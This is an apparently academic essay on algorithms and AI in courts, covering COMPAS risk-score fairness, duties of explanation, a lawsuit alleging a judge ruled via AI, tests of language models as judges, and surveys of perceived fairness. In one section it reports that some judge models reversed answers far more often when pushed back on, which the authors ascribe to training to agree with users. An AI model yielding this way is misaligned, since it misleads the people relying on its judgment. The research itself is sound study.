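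Suppose a risk score has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups. If the first group has a base rate of 0.5, its false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 0.40. If the second has a base rate of 0.3, its false positive rate is 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6, or about 0.17.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
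| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A designer could close the gap only by giving up something else. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 17% while keeping 60% of flags correct would mean missing about 74% of its reoffenders instead of 40%. Raising the second group's rate to 40% would mean flagging another 160 people who would not reoffend, and only 39% of that group's flags would then be correct. This trade-off is unavoidable unless the base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly. Combining ProPublica's error rates with the 60% figure gives base rates in Broward of roughly 50% for Black defendants and 40% for white defendants.

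So Northpointe and ProPublica were each right about their own measure. This does not show that COMPAS was fair, partly because studies like these count rearrests or convictions, and police do not catch every offender or patrol every neighbourhood equally. Fairness also depends on what happens to people with high scores. As Chouldechova points out, unequal error rates become unequal treatment when a high score brings a stricter penalty. If a county used the scores to offer drug treatment, a false positive might do little harm beyond wasting a treatment place.

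We can ask whether COMPAS is just without treating it as an agent. It has no intentions, but people chose its formula and could have chosen another. A tax schedule can be unjust for the same reason. The question is whether the rule is fair when it gives harmless people in one group a 40% chance of a high-risk label and harmless people in another a 17% chance. Any blame belongs to whoever adopted the rule.

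### From power to explanation

Northpointe was in a position to make that choice for every court that used its product. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, uses COMPAS as an example of how software concentrates power. No single person could once influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions without going through legislatures or courts. Northpointe's chief executive could do so by telling the engineers to favour one understanding of fairness over another. Lazar builds an argument on this kind of power:

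1. Those who govern others through computer systems have power over them, and such power needs legitimacy and proper authority as well as good results.
2. Power has legitimacy and proper authority only if the people who authorise it can find out that it does. This is the publicity requirement.
3. They can find out only if the powerful can explain how decisions are made and who makes them.
4. So those who govern through computer systems must be able to explain their decisions to the political community.

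Lazar defends the opening premise by defining power as one-way control over other people's prospects, options or attitudes. Even well-used power exposes people to wrongful interference, puts some above others and takes decisions away from the community. Legitimacy limits the damage through rules that people can know in advance, consistent treatment, a chance to answer the evidence and some way of holding the powerful to account. Those who govern get proper authority from democratic authorisation.

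Lazar gives several arguments for publicity. People cannot hold officials to standards without knowing whether the officials meet them. Authorisation also resembles consent, which counts for little when people do not know what they are agreeing to. Lazar imagines a town that secretly deputises 100 litter constables and keeps no record. When one of them orders you to pick up some rubbish, you cannot tell that he is a constable, so Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him authority over you.

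The constable example supports less than the argument needs, because the constable could solve his problem by showing a badge, without explaining his reasoning. Horne had the equivalent of a badge, but he could not show who had authorised Northpointe to decide how much an early arrest should count. Lazar does ask for an audit trail from each decision back to the public, and he objects when contractors adapt the law without authority. The case for explaining the formula itself rests more on legitimacy, since nobody can check that a court treats like cases alike without knowing what it counts as alike.

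Lazar wants a fairly modest explanation. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to learn which rules and data a system uses, whether a small change in the data would change the result, and who is responsible. The explanation doesn't have to cover the mathematics or come with every decision, as long as it is available on request. If people could use it to game the system, their elected representatives can receive it in private instead. COMPAS did not meet even this standard in Wisconsin. The state's highest court asked how the program worked and mostly did not find out, partly because it had turned away the company that could have explained it.

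Lazar also answers the objection that a good justification of the outcome is enough. He replies that such a justification does not show how the powerful reached the decision or whether they had the right to make it, and that people may need explanations most when a decision was unjustified.

A harder objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would take a drug that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that people have reason to overthrow even a wise dictator, and that medicine is different because it has clinical trials, trusted doctors and interests that doctors and patients share. He thinks trials are inconceivable where a judge detains someone because of a predicted arrest, since there is no fact about what that person would have done if free. He is right that nobody can observe this, but researchers have now randomised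 which judges see a score and compared the results.

### Explanations for one person or for the public

Lazar thinks the explanation is owed mainly to the political community. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that the person affected has a right to one too. She bases this right on informed self-advocacy, her term for being able to put your interests to decision-makers, adjust your behaviour to the rules and get mistakes corrected. Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial* can do none of this because he never learns the charge or the rules. Vredenburgh argues that this interest is weighty enough to justify a right in institutions people cannot avoid, as long as the right is not too burdensome.

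To keep the cost down, she asks for the general rule, the main reasons for it, and facts about what people can usually do to get a different result, rather than a full history of each decision. Institutions should also provide free experts, like the caseworkers in welfare offices, because few people can use even a simple explanation without help. Where the stakes are high and a decision imposes harm, she would rule out procedures so opaque that people cannot learn how to follow the rules.

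A prison sentence is one of the clearest cases of high-stakes harm. Loomis needed to be able to challenge his COMPAS score. Advice on how to lower it would have been of limited use, since these scores rest largely on criminal history and he could not undo 12 arrests.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk doubts that explanations of individual decisions give people as much power as their defenders suppose. One popular kind tells people what would have changed the result. Pamuk imagines a child protection system telling parents that they can keep their child if they move house or get mental health treatment. The parents would have little choice but to obey, even if they didn't know whether the advice made sense, so the state would gain power over their lives. Another approach discloses how the model works. Most people cannot interpret this information, so they come to depend on AI experts, who often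 work for the companies that built the system and have interests of their own.

Pamuk proposes that officials instead justify the whole system in public, including its aims, which errors it accepts to avoid others, and how it affects different groups. In 2020 the British government cancelled exams and used an algorithm to assign school-leaving grades, and almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected. Pamuk argues that the algorithm would have passed Lazar's tests, because it was properly authorised, followed rules and did not discriminate on legally protected grounds. The public still judged it unfair to state schools once the government's explanations made the design choices clear, and two senior officials resigned.

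Her proposal fits the dispute over race well. ProPublica measured COMPAS's error rates without access to the formula, by comparing scores with what defendants later did. Wisconsin could have published similar figures and defended the balance it had struck. But Loomis could not have learned from a defence of the whole system whether his own score was wrong. Vredenburgh's free experts might have helped him. Pamuk's worry about dependence is less serious if such experts work for the defendant, as a public defender does.

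An explanation also does not give someone the means to challenge a decision. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes letting people rerun a system with altered inputs to see whether the result changes, which can be done without revealing the formula. Loomis could then have tested how much each arrest affected his score. Stewart examined 168 legal disputes over algorithms. Among those that had ended, people who got at least partial access to the evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and people who got none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach court and does not show that access causes success.

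### Whether judges are any easier to read

Lazar cites John Zerilli and colleagues for the worry that demanding explanations only from machines is a double standard, since human judges are opaque too. He thinks this worry is too pessimistic about human reasoning. He adds that institutions can explain a decision without knowing what the official was thinking, by stating what procedure the official followed, what evidence they used, what reasons they gave and who authorised them to decide. He asks the same of machines. Vredenburgh also applies her right to explanation to human bureaucracies, but thinks the demands on algorithms should be at least as strict, because algorithms are often easier to explain.

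A judge's stated reasons can be poor evidence of what drove the decision. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on judges and risk tools, most of it American. It cites Ebbesen and Konecni, who found in 1975 that judges setting bail claimed to weigh many factors but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a simple two-factor rule best accounted for three-quarters of the participants' bail decisions.

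This weakens Lazar's reply, though an appeal court can still test a judge's stated reasons against the law. It is a weak defence of COMPAS, because Northpointe could publish its formula, whereas nobody can publish the contents of a judge's mind. The formula is probably simple, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct it point to something close to a weighted sum. Abrahamson cited research in which a model using only a person's sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did. If that research is right, courts would lose little accuracy by switching to a formula that anyone can read.

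### How the tools compare with judges

The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a tool gives a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not reoffend. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report values of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, and 0.57 to 0.75 in the larger studies of sentencing tools. These tools do better than chance, but they often rank people wrongly. Most use older statistical methods instead of modern machine learning, so the figures may not hold for newer systems.

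A review of 11 studies found that pretrial tools mostly predicted about equally well across racial groups, although three studies found them less accurate for defendants of colour. Most of this research uses the kind of measure Northpointe used, so unequal false positive rates could easily go unnoticed.

Comparing tools with judges is difficult because nobody can see what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this by using the fact that bail cases were randomly assigned to strict and lenient judges. In their simulations, a machine-learning model could have cut misconduct, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, while reducing racial disparities. The judges had released people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk. That model was built for research, but American courts use a scoring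 tool called the Public Safety Assessment before trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that it made more errors than the judges and was unnecessarily harsh.

Researchers have tested whether a tool's advice improves judges' decisions, in the kind of trial that Lazar thought inconceivable. In 1,891 cases, they randomised whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation. Judges who saw it followed it about 70% of the time. Their rates of false positives and false negatives did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it, and this held across race and sex. Seeing the recommendation did not make judges' decisions measurably more accurate, so this tool gives little support to the objection that accuracy matters more than explanation.

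## A judge alleged to have relied wholly on AI

T. Matthew Phillips, a party to family court proceedings in Nevada, sued his judge, Mari Parlade, in federal court, alleging that she had relied wholly on artificial intelligence to rule against him. In the Wisconsin case, by contrast, nobody doubted that Judge Horne had chosen Loomis's sentence himself. No court has tested Phillips's allegation, and Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, points out that no fact in the federal decision supports it.

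Yona's *No Can Sue* reports that Parlade denied five of Phillips's motions in one document, calling them frivolous because they lacked a heading that the local rules require, "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". Phillips said the heading was there but not in capital letters. He inferred that a program had missed it and that nobody had checked. This is weak evidence that she relied on AI, since a hurried clerk could make the same mistake, and a current language model would probably handle lower-case letters better than a simple word search. Phillips's history didn't help him either, as Magistrate Judge Nancy Koppe, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), counted at least ten federal cases he had brought over alleged misconduct connected with state courts, none of which he had won.

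### What the federal court decided

Phillips had to overcome judicial immunity, which stops people from suing judges for damages over their rulings, even malicious ones. It has two exceptions, for acts that are not judicial and for acts clearly outside the judge's jurisdiction. Phillips claimed both, arguing that a ruling made "without any discretionary human thought" is not a judicial act, and that a judge who delegates all her decision-making has no jurisdiction to rule.

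On 12 August 2026, Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case for good. Reason quotes the four factors she used to decide whether Parlade's act was judicial: whether it was a normal function of a judge, whether it happened in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute centred on a case before the judge, and whether it arose from dealings with the judge in her official capacity. None of these concerns how a judge reaches a decision. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, so Parlade had immunity even if everything Phillips alleged was true.

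Phillips's argument resembles the majority's view in *Pintarich*, the Australian tax case, that there is no decision without a mental process. Navarro, like the dissenting judge there, looked at outward circumstances. But judicial immunity is meant only to make losing litigants appeal instead of suing the judge, and it covers some very bad ways of deciding cases. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court gave immunity to a judge who had approved the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing. A ruling can therefore count as a judicial act for immunity and still be deeply unfair.

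Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI, whether a judge may delegate a ruling to it, or whether such a ruling would violate the constitutional right to a fair tribunal. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who covered the case for Reason, notes that litigants can still raise such objections on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings.

An appeal court did act on a judge's use of AI that October. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) recounts that a federal judge in Mississippi had issued an order that cited a nonexistent decision, misquoted the law under challenge and relied on statements from fictitious people. The judge's court admitted that a law clerk had used generative AI, but called the errors clerical. The Fifth Circuit vacated the judge's injunction and reassigned the case to another judge. It objected to the distortion of the law and the appearance of bias,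 so it did not have to decide what would be wrong with an AI ruling without mistakes.

### Whether a machine can give someone a hearing

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller distinguished social procedures by how the people affected take part in them. People take part in elections by voting, in contracts by negotiating, and in court cases by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. Fuller held that anything that makes this participation meaningless destroys the integrity of adjudication, so a hearing is a sham if the judge decides on grounds unrelated to the parties' arguments.

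The need to consider the parties' arguments once seemed enough to rule out a computer as judge. COMPAS took in answers to set questions, and Loomis could not argue with it. A language model, however, could process Phillips's motions and his reply that the heading was there all along. Lawfare describes an experiment in which a model gave impressive answers to questions that judges had asked lawyers in *TikTok v. Garland*. But the experiment tested the model as an advocate, not on a judge's task of weighing competing arguments.

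In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested 20 model set-ups as judges. The cases were 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had split. Four models of varying skill, three of which also served as judges, wrote arguments for each side. The researchers then gave the judge models the facts and one argument per side, assigning the advocates at random, about 24,000 times in all. If advocacy made no difference, each advocate would win half the time, so the researchers measured persuadability by how far the win rate departed from half.

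The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge model. Suttle and Lillis also swapped the order of the arguments, which should make no legal difference. In another test, they let a model decide without any arguments and then showed it only the case for the opposite result. Four of the judge models show how differently they behaved:

| Judge model | Stronger advocate's wins in the most uneven pairing | Results that changed when the order was swapped | Answers that changed after a one-sided argument |
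|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (larger thinking budget) | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano (minimal reasoning) | 63% | 58% | 82% |

More than half of GPT-5-nano's results depended on which side came first, so it was probably failing to tell strong arguments from weak ones, although it looks like the most independent judge in the first column of figures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 seem to have been mostly consistent in their judgments.

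The content of the arguments had some effect. When an advocate model argued against itself, the version given the real lawyers' arguments won more often in all eight match-ups, but by small margins. Other results are harder to explain as a response to reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 11% of the time when it was given the opposing argument fresh, but 55% of the time when the same argument came as a reply to its own earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to training that makes models agree with their users. A litigant who asked such a model to reconsider might do better than one who made the same argument at the start.

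Suttle (2026) cautions in *Judge Dread?* that nobody knows whether human judges are more or less persuadable than the paper's AI models, because finding out would mean experimenting on judges. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### What remains of Fuller's argument

The objection that AI judges cannot respond to reasons therefore no longer holds for all of them, though it does hold for some. Any court could now pass or fail Fuller's standard. A human judge who rejected five motions over capital letters without reading the arguments would fail it, and a model that worked through the arguments would do better.

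If a model would have ruled for Phillips had his brief come first, then the order of the briefs settled the outcome, not his arguments. That is the sort of irrelevant ground Fuller had in mind. This defect is a matter of degree, and developers may be able to reduce it.

Fuller also thought that judges should give reasons, since otherwise the parties have to trust that the judge understood their arguments. A model will readily write an opinion, but the law professor Eric Posner warned in an April 2026 lecture that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. The research on bail suggests the same is true of judges. Unlike a judge's decision, though, a model's can be tested by anyone with access to the model, who can delete a party's best argument, run the case again and see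 whether the result changes. An AI court that allowed this could give litigants better evidence that it had considered their arguments than a human court can.

It would also have to tell them that a model was deciding. Phillips addressed his motions to Parlade. If a model had ruled on them, its instructions might have shaped the result as much as the law did, and he could not have challenged instructions he had never seen.

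Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, raises an objection that better performance would not remove. Even if a system accurately predicted how a good judge would rule, it would do so from correlations between features such as syntax patterns in legal texts. On this view, a correct ruling from a machine is like a correct answer copied from someone who did the work. How much this matters to the litigant is unclear. If changing the argument reliably changes the result as the law requires, the litigant has the influence Fuller wanted, whatever happens inside the machine. The litigant may still lack someone who has understood the argument, but Fuller's account does not explain why that would matter for its own sake.

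Participation can also fail on the litigant's side. IBTimes UK's *Lawyer Used AI to Answer Nearly Every Question From a Judge* describes an Illinois hearing at which a lawyer typed the judge's questions into his phone and read out the replies. In an order of 30 November 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel wrote that she saw no sign that he had checked whether the arguments were accurate or served his client, and she banned the practice in her courtroom. The lawyer replied that AI helps employees to challenge companies with far more resources. He has a point, because a worker who cannot afford a good lawyer doesn't participate very effectively either. But if a model had also been deciding the case, a dispute about a man's job could have gone from complaint to judgment without any person thinking about the arguments.

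### Respect and equality between judge and judged

Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, argues in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011) that law treats people as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. Unlike an official deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, a court must therefore hear from the person it is dealing with, even if the case against that person is overwhelming and the hearing would not change the result.

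A language model can restate a litigant's view, often accurately. The American Arbitration Association, which runs private alternatives to court, has built this into an AI arbitrator. In *All rise for JudgeGPT*, Feiner describes how the system checks with each side that it has understood their account of the facts, which is more than many human judges do. On the institutional view, the association could show respect this way, because it designed a procedure that takes each party's account seriously. On the relational view, it could not, because recognition respect needs someone to whom it matters that the litigant is a person.

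Waldron describes a way of governing people, so his account seems to fit the institutional view better. But if, as Phillips alleged, the court invited him to address a judge and then secretly let a program deal with him, it showed him little respect on either view.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson expect arguments based on machines' mistakes to weaken as the technology improves. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they base the case for human judges on democratic equality instead. They argue that those who judge others should be open to judgment themselves, so that the two could in principle change places. A juror who convicts a neighbour, for example, knows that a jury could one day convict her. Citizens then judge one another rather than being judged by a superior class, and the paper concludes that the legal system will be ready for robot judges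 when it also has robot defendants.

Improving a model's legal ability would not answer this argument, because the model still could not go to prison or lose custody of a child. Having a judge sign the model's ruling unread would not answer it either, because the judge could change places with the defendant but would not have judged him.

However, the argument would also seem to disqualify some human judges. A judge with citizenship will never face deportation, and a well-paid one is unlikely to need a poverty grant, yet few people think they should not hear such cases. If it is enough that judges live under the same legal system as everyone else, a defender of AI courts could reply that the legislators who adopt such a court would live under it too. One possible answer is that a legislator chooses general rules, whereas a verdict requires a fresh judgment about one person. That answer is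 persuasive for a criminal jury, the example the paper develops at length, but less so when two companies disagree over an invoice.

### Judging the ruling instead of the judge

Volokh had proposed a more permissive standard in 2019. A panel of experts would compare opinions written by AI and by human judges without knowing which were which. If the AI's opinions persuaded the panel at least as well, he argued, society should accept the AI as a judge, however it works internally. He chose persuasion as the measure because experts often disagree about the right answer in hard cases.

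Models might already do well on such a test. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, sixteen American law professors compared anonymous answers to 40 questions about contract law. They preferred the models' answers to their colleagues' about 75% of the time, and flagged 3.5% of the models' answers as harmful, compared with 12% of the professors'. These were short answers for students, so they are only indirect evidence about judgments. But *Generative Misinterpretation*, a 2026 law review article, argues that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

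A bigger difficulty for Volokh is that different models can defend opposite results. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five leading AI systems gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other side can get full compensation. In the basic version of the question, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. If both wrote excellent opinions, Volokh's panel could approve both, and whoever chose the model would in effect have chosen the law. Northpointe's chief executive had a similar power over bail and sentencing.

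Passing the test would also not show that the machine was entitled to rule, just as skill does not entitle an investor to take over a friend's money. It would not show that the public would find an AI court fair, either. Volokh could reply that a legislature can authorise an AI court once it has proved good enough. Phillips's complaint would then be that nobody had authorised this one. If his heading really was there, the ruling would also have failed on quality.

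Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), rejects a general right to a human decision-maker. He argues that the usual grounds for such a right, including accuracy, participation and reasons, do not reliably favour humans over machines. People design and train the machines, so human and machine decisions are less distinct than they seem. People also make many decisions without an individual hearing, and a right of appeal from a machine to a person could make results worse if the machine is more accurate. Huq instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision that meets standards of due process, privacy and equality.

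The earlier cases partly support Huq. People staffed the South African appeal tribunal, but it could not consider new evidence, so a right to a human decision achieved little there. Phillips would have gained more from a procedure that caught mistakes about headings than from a guarantee of a human decision-maker. But Huq argues against a general right to a human decision, and a right limited to criminal verdicts could still be justified. His comparisons of accuracy and reasons also do not answer Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, because their argument would hold even if the machine were better at both.

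### How models compare with judges

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and a colleague, Shivam Saran, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. The experiment's four versions varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's ruling agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, but the judges had been somewhat more lenient or severe depending on the defendant's character.

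In a later experiment, the researchers asked newer models, including GPT-5, which state's law should apply to a claim from a car accident. Human judges had given inconsistent answers and sometimes made mistakes, but GPT-5 applied the governing rule correctly every time. The researchers counted any departure from the law as an error, although some legal standards give judges discretion to depart from the most obvious reading. The experiment also covered only one technical question, with an answer that lawyers could largely agree on.

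This helps explain why other studies find models less consistent. Suttle cites research by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which the same model often reached different conclusions when asked the same hard question repeatedly. Perfect consistency on a question with a clear answer does not carry over to a question that divides appeal judges.

Posner and Saran infer that GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals because it decided much as law students do. Norton, a bankruptcy judge, quotes their argument that human judges' willingness to depart from rules is a strength when following them would have bad results. Their inference holds only if professionals depart from the rules for good reasons. Mercy towards a teenager caught by a badly drafted law is a good reason, but liking one war crimes defendant more than another mostly isn't. An unsympathetic defendant might therefore reasonably prefer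 GPT-4o.

In his lecture, Posner added that models learn from published opinions, which give the "official story" of how judges decide and leave out much of what moves them. A model might therefore follow the law more faithfully than the judges who wrote the opinions, or it might lack the judgment that makes the law tolerable. For a case that could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". This argument is about accountability, and it is stronger in harder cases, because the law does not settle them and someone has to take responsibility for the choice.

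Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, identify another problem that tests of legal rules can miss. A court must reach a judgment even when the evidence is too thin to show what happened. Rules on the burden of proof, some of them unwritten, then determine who loses. A model that simply picks the more likely account may fail to apply these rules, and Robodebt showed the harm done when an automated system puts the burden on the wrong side. Linna and Linna recommend starting with simple cases and leaving complex ones until the technology can handle them.

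### How far courts and arbitrators have gone

Many American judges already use AI for parts of their work. Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* reports that, in a survey of 112 federal judges, more than 60% had used AI at least once in their judicial work and about 22% used it daily or weekly. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who helped write the study, uses AI to produce timelines and suggest questions for lawyers. In areas he knows well, he sometimes decides the case himself and then has AI draft the ruling.

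A judge who decides the case before asking AI for a draft still makes the judgment himself, at least if he reads the draft closely. A judge who asks for the draft first is more like the official who sees a red banner before reading the file. Litigants usually cannot tell which happened, because the finished ruling looks the same and judges do not always disclose that they used AI.

Rule-makers have mostly tried to stop AI from making the decision itself. In 2025, the High Court of Kerala, India, told its district judges not to use AI tools to reach findings or judgments. The same year, Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, said AI should not replace human judges. Suttle reports that Ireland's Judicial Council cautions judges against relying on AI for legal analysis, and that the European Union's AI Act classes AI in the justice system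 as high-risk.

Private arbitration has gone further. The American Arbitration Association's system, which uses OpenAI's models, handles disputes argued on documents alone. Suttle quotes the association's chief technology officer as saying that the concept is "to let the AI lead" while the human's role is to "review and validate" its output. The human review is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, since no award goes out without human approval. It could still become nominal review if the arbitrators approve awards without forming their own view of the documents.

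In arbitration, the machine's authority comes from the parties' agreement to use it. Two companies that knowingly choose a cheap and fast AI arbitrator have little reason to complain that no human judged them. Consent means much less when an employer or a phone company puts an AI arbitration clause in a standard contract that nobody can negotiate. Parties who agree to a human arbitrator have also not agreed to a chatbot, and a court in Quebec recently annulled an arbitration award that appeared to be largely the work of AI.

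## Experiments on how fair people find human, machine and mixed courts

Volokh would let a panel of experts decide whether an AI judge was good enough. The public might still reject the AI's rulings, and psychologists have found that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that 56% of Americans in a 2018 survey thought it unacceptable to use automated risk scores in parole decisions. The survey result doesn't show whether people object to the machine, the secrecy or the lack of a hearing. Researchers have tried to separate these objections by writing stories that vary each feature independently and asking people how fair the procedure seems.

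### Three stories about John Smith

For *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) recruited 1,710 Americans in September 2020, a sample that matched the national population on age, gender, race and politics. Each participant read one of three stories about John Smith, a 25-year-old. In the first, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera because he sees a smudge on the lens, and the dispute goes to arbitration. In the second, police found four pounds of marijuana in his car, and he asks for bail because his family depends on his wages. In the third, he waved a gun at a bank teller during a robbery and she died of a heart attack, and he asks for a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He loses in all three stories, and in the third he gets the maximum sentence of 15 years.

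The other details varied at random. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. John either had a hearing or did not. In hearings before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm used them to assess his credibility and emotions. The decision was also either "interpretable" or not. If it was, anyone could follow the reasoning on a flowchart and see how a different fact would have changed the result. Participants then rated how much they agreed that the procedure was fair, from 1 to 7.

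| Story | Mean rating, human | Mean rating, algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentence | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

Across all three stories, the algorithm scored an average of 0.47 points lower than the human. The gap looks wider for a prison sentence than for a camera, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The kind of case mattered more than the kind of judge. Participants rated a human arbitrator in the camera dispute lower than an algorithm that sentenced a man to 15 years in prison. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia suggest that people may distrust private arbitration, though the stories differ in many other ways.

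### What a hearing or a reason can add

In a second experiment, in March 2021, the researchers gave 5,086 people only the bail story. The gap was 0.58 points. Averaged over both kinds of judge, a hearing raised the rating by 0.29 points and an interpretable decision by 0.30.

| Bail procedure | Mean rating, human | Mean rating, algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
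| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Not interpretable | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| Interpretable | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

So people did not dismiss a hearing before a machine as the kind of sham Fuller described. The benefit of a hearing may be slightly larger than measured here, because about a fifth of participants misremembered whether John had one.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia propose "algorithmic offsetting", making up for the unpopularity of a machine judge with better procedure. People rated an algorithm that held a hearing and gave an interpretable decision about as fair as a human judge who did neither. But this compares the best machine procedure with the worst human one. Human judges gained at least as much from each improvement, so the gap in perceived fairness did not shrink when both followed the same procedure. Offsetting could therefore help where human decisions are rushed and unexplained,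 and where a machine could cheaply offer everyone a hearing, but people would still see a human judge as fairer than a machine that followed the same procedure.

A different remedy narrowed the fairness gap between human and automated decisions on equal terms. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany three official decisions, about an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place and a student applying for a master's degree. Some participants saw letters signed by an official, and others saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

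The researchers also varied the reasons given for the decision. In the daycare case, some letters refused the place without giving a reason. Others added that the decision followed "the applicable regulations", or gave the general rule for allocating places. The most personalised letters told the mother either that the centres she had chosen were full, or that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.

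When the letter gave no reason, an empty phrase or a general rule, people rated automated decisions at least 0.47 points below human ones on a seven-point scale. The gap fell to 0.17 points when the letter gave the actual cause, and to 0.21 when it described what would have changed the result. With these two explanations, the gap almost disappeared for university admission, but for daycare it was still 0.26 and 0.36 points, down from 0.63 with no reason. Perhaps people already assume that an official had a reason, so seeing it written down adds less than it does for an automated decision.

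Part of this improvement may have little to do with procedure. The rating combined two questions, one about whether the outcome was fair and one about whether the applicant was treated fairly, and participants answered them very similarly. Someone who learns that every centre was full has good reason to think the refusal was correct, whatever they think of the process. The researchers also wrote the reasons themselves, so the experiment does not show that a real system could give true ones.

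The empty phrase, that the decision follows the applicable regulations, raised ratings by about 0.4 points for human decisions and 0.3 for automated ones, even though it is true of every lawful decision. When an official decided on university admission, the phrase scored about as well as a proper explanation. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia had warned that a court could exploit such reactions by holding long hearings that change nothing or by giving soothing but false explanations.

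### Whether people want accuracy or something else

The gap may exist because people want a judge who can understand them. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested this by asking the bail participants four more questions: how often the decision-maker was right, whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it had understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good chance to put his case. They estimated how much of the gap in fairness ratings came from each belief. If all of it came from beliefs about accuracy, people who thought the judge and the algorithm equally accurate would also think them equally fair.

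Accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, thoroughness for 27%, feeling understood for 12% and having a voice for 2%. The researchers infer that the gap could close or reverse once machines are visibly more accurate than judges.

This inference is less certain than the percentages make it seem. The researchers randomised who decided John's case but could not randomise what participants believed about accuracy, and they acknowledge that their method rests on a strong assumption that nobody can verify. Participants also answered the fairness question first. Someone who had just called the algorithm unfair might then have rated it as less accurate to be consistent, so the fairness judgment could have caused the belief about accuracy rather than resulted from it.

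A more direct test is to tell people how often a system makes mistakes and vary the number. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) did this in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, using a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between two hiring systems that might assess them. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, and differed in who decided and what an applicant could do about a rejection. The table shows how much each change raised the chance that people would choose a system.

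| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human looks again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
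| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

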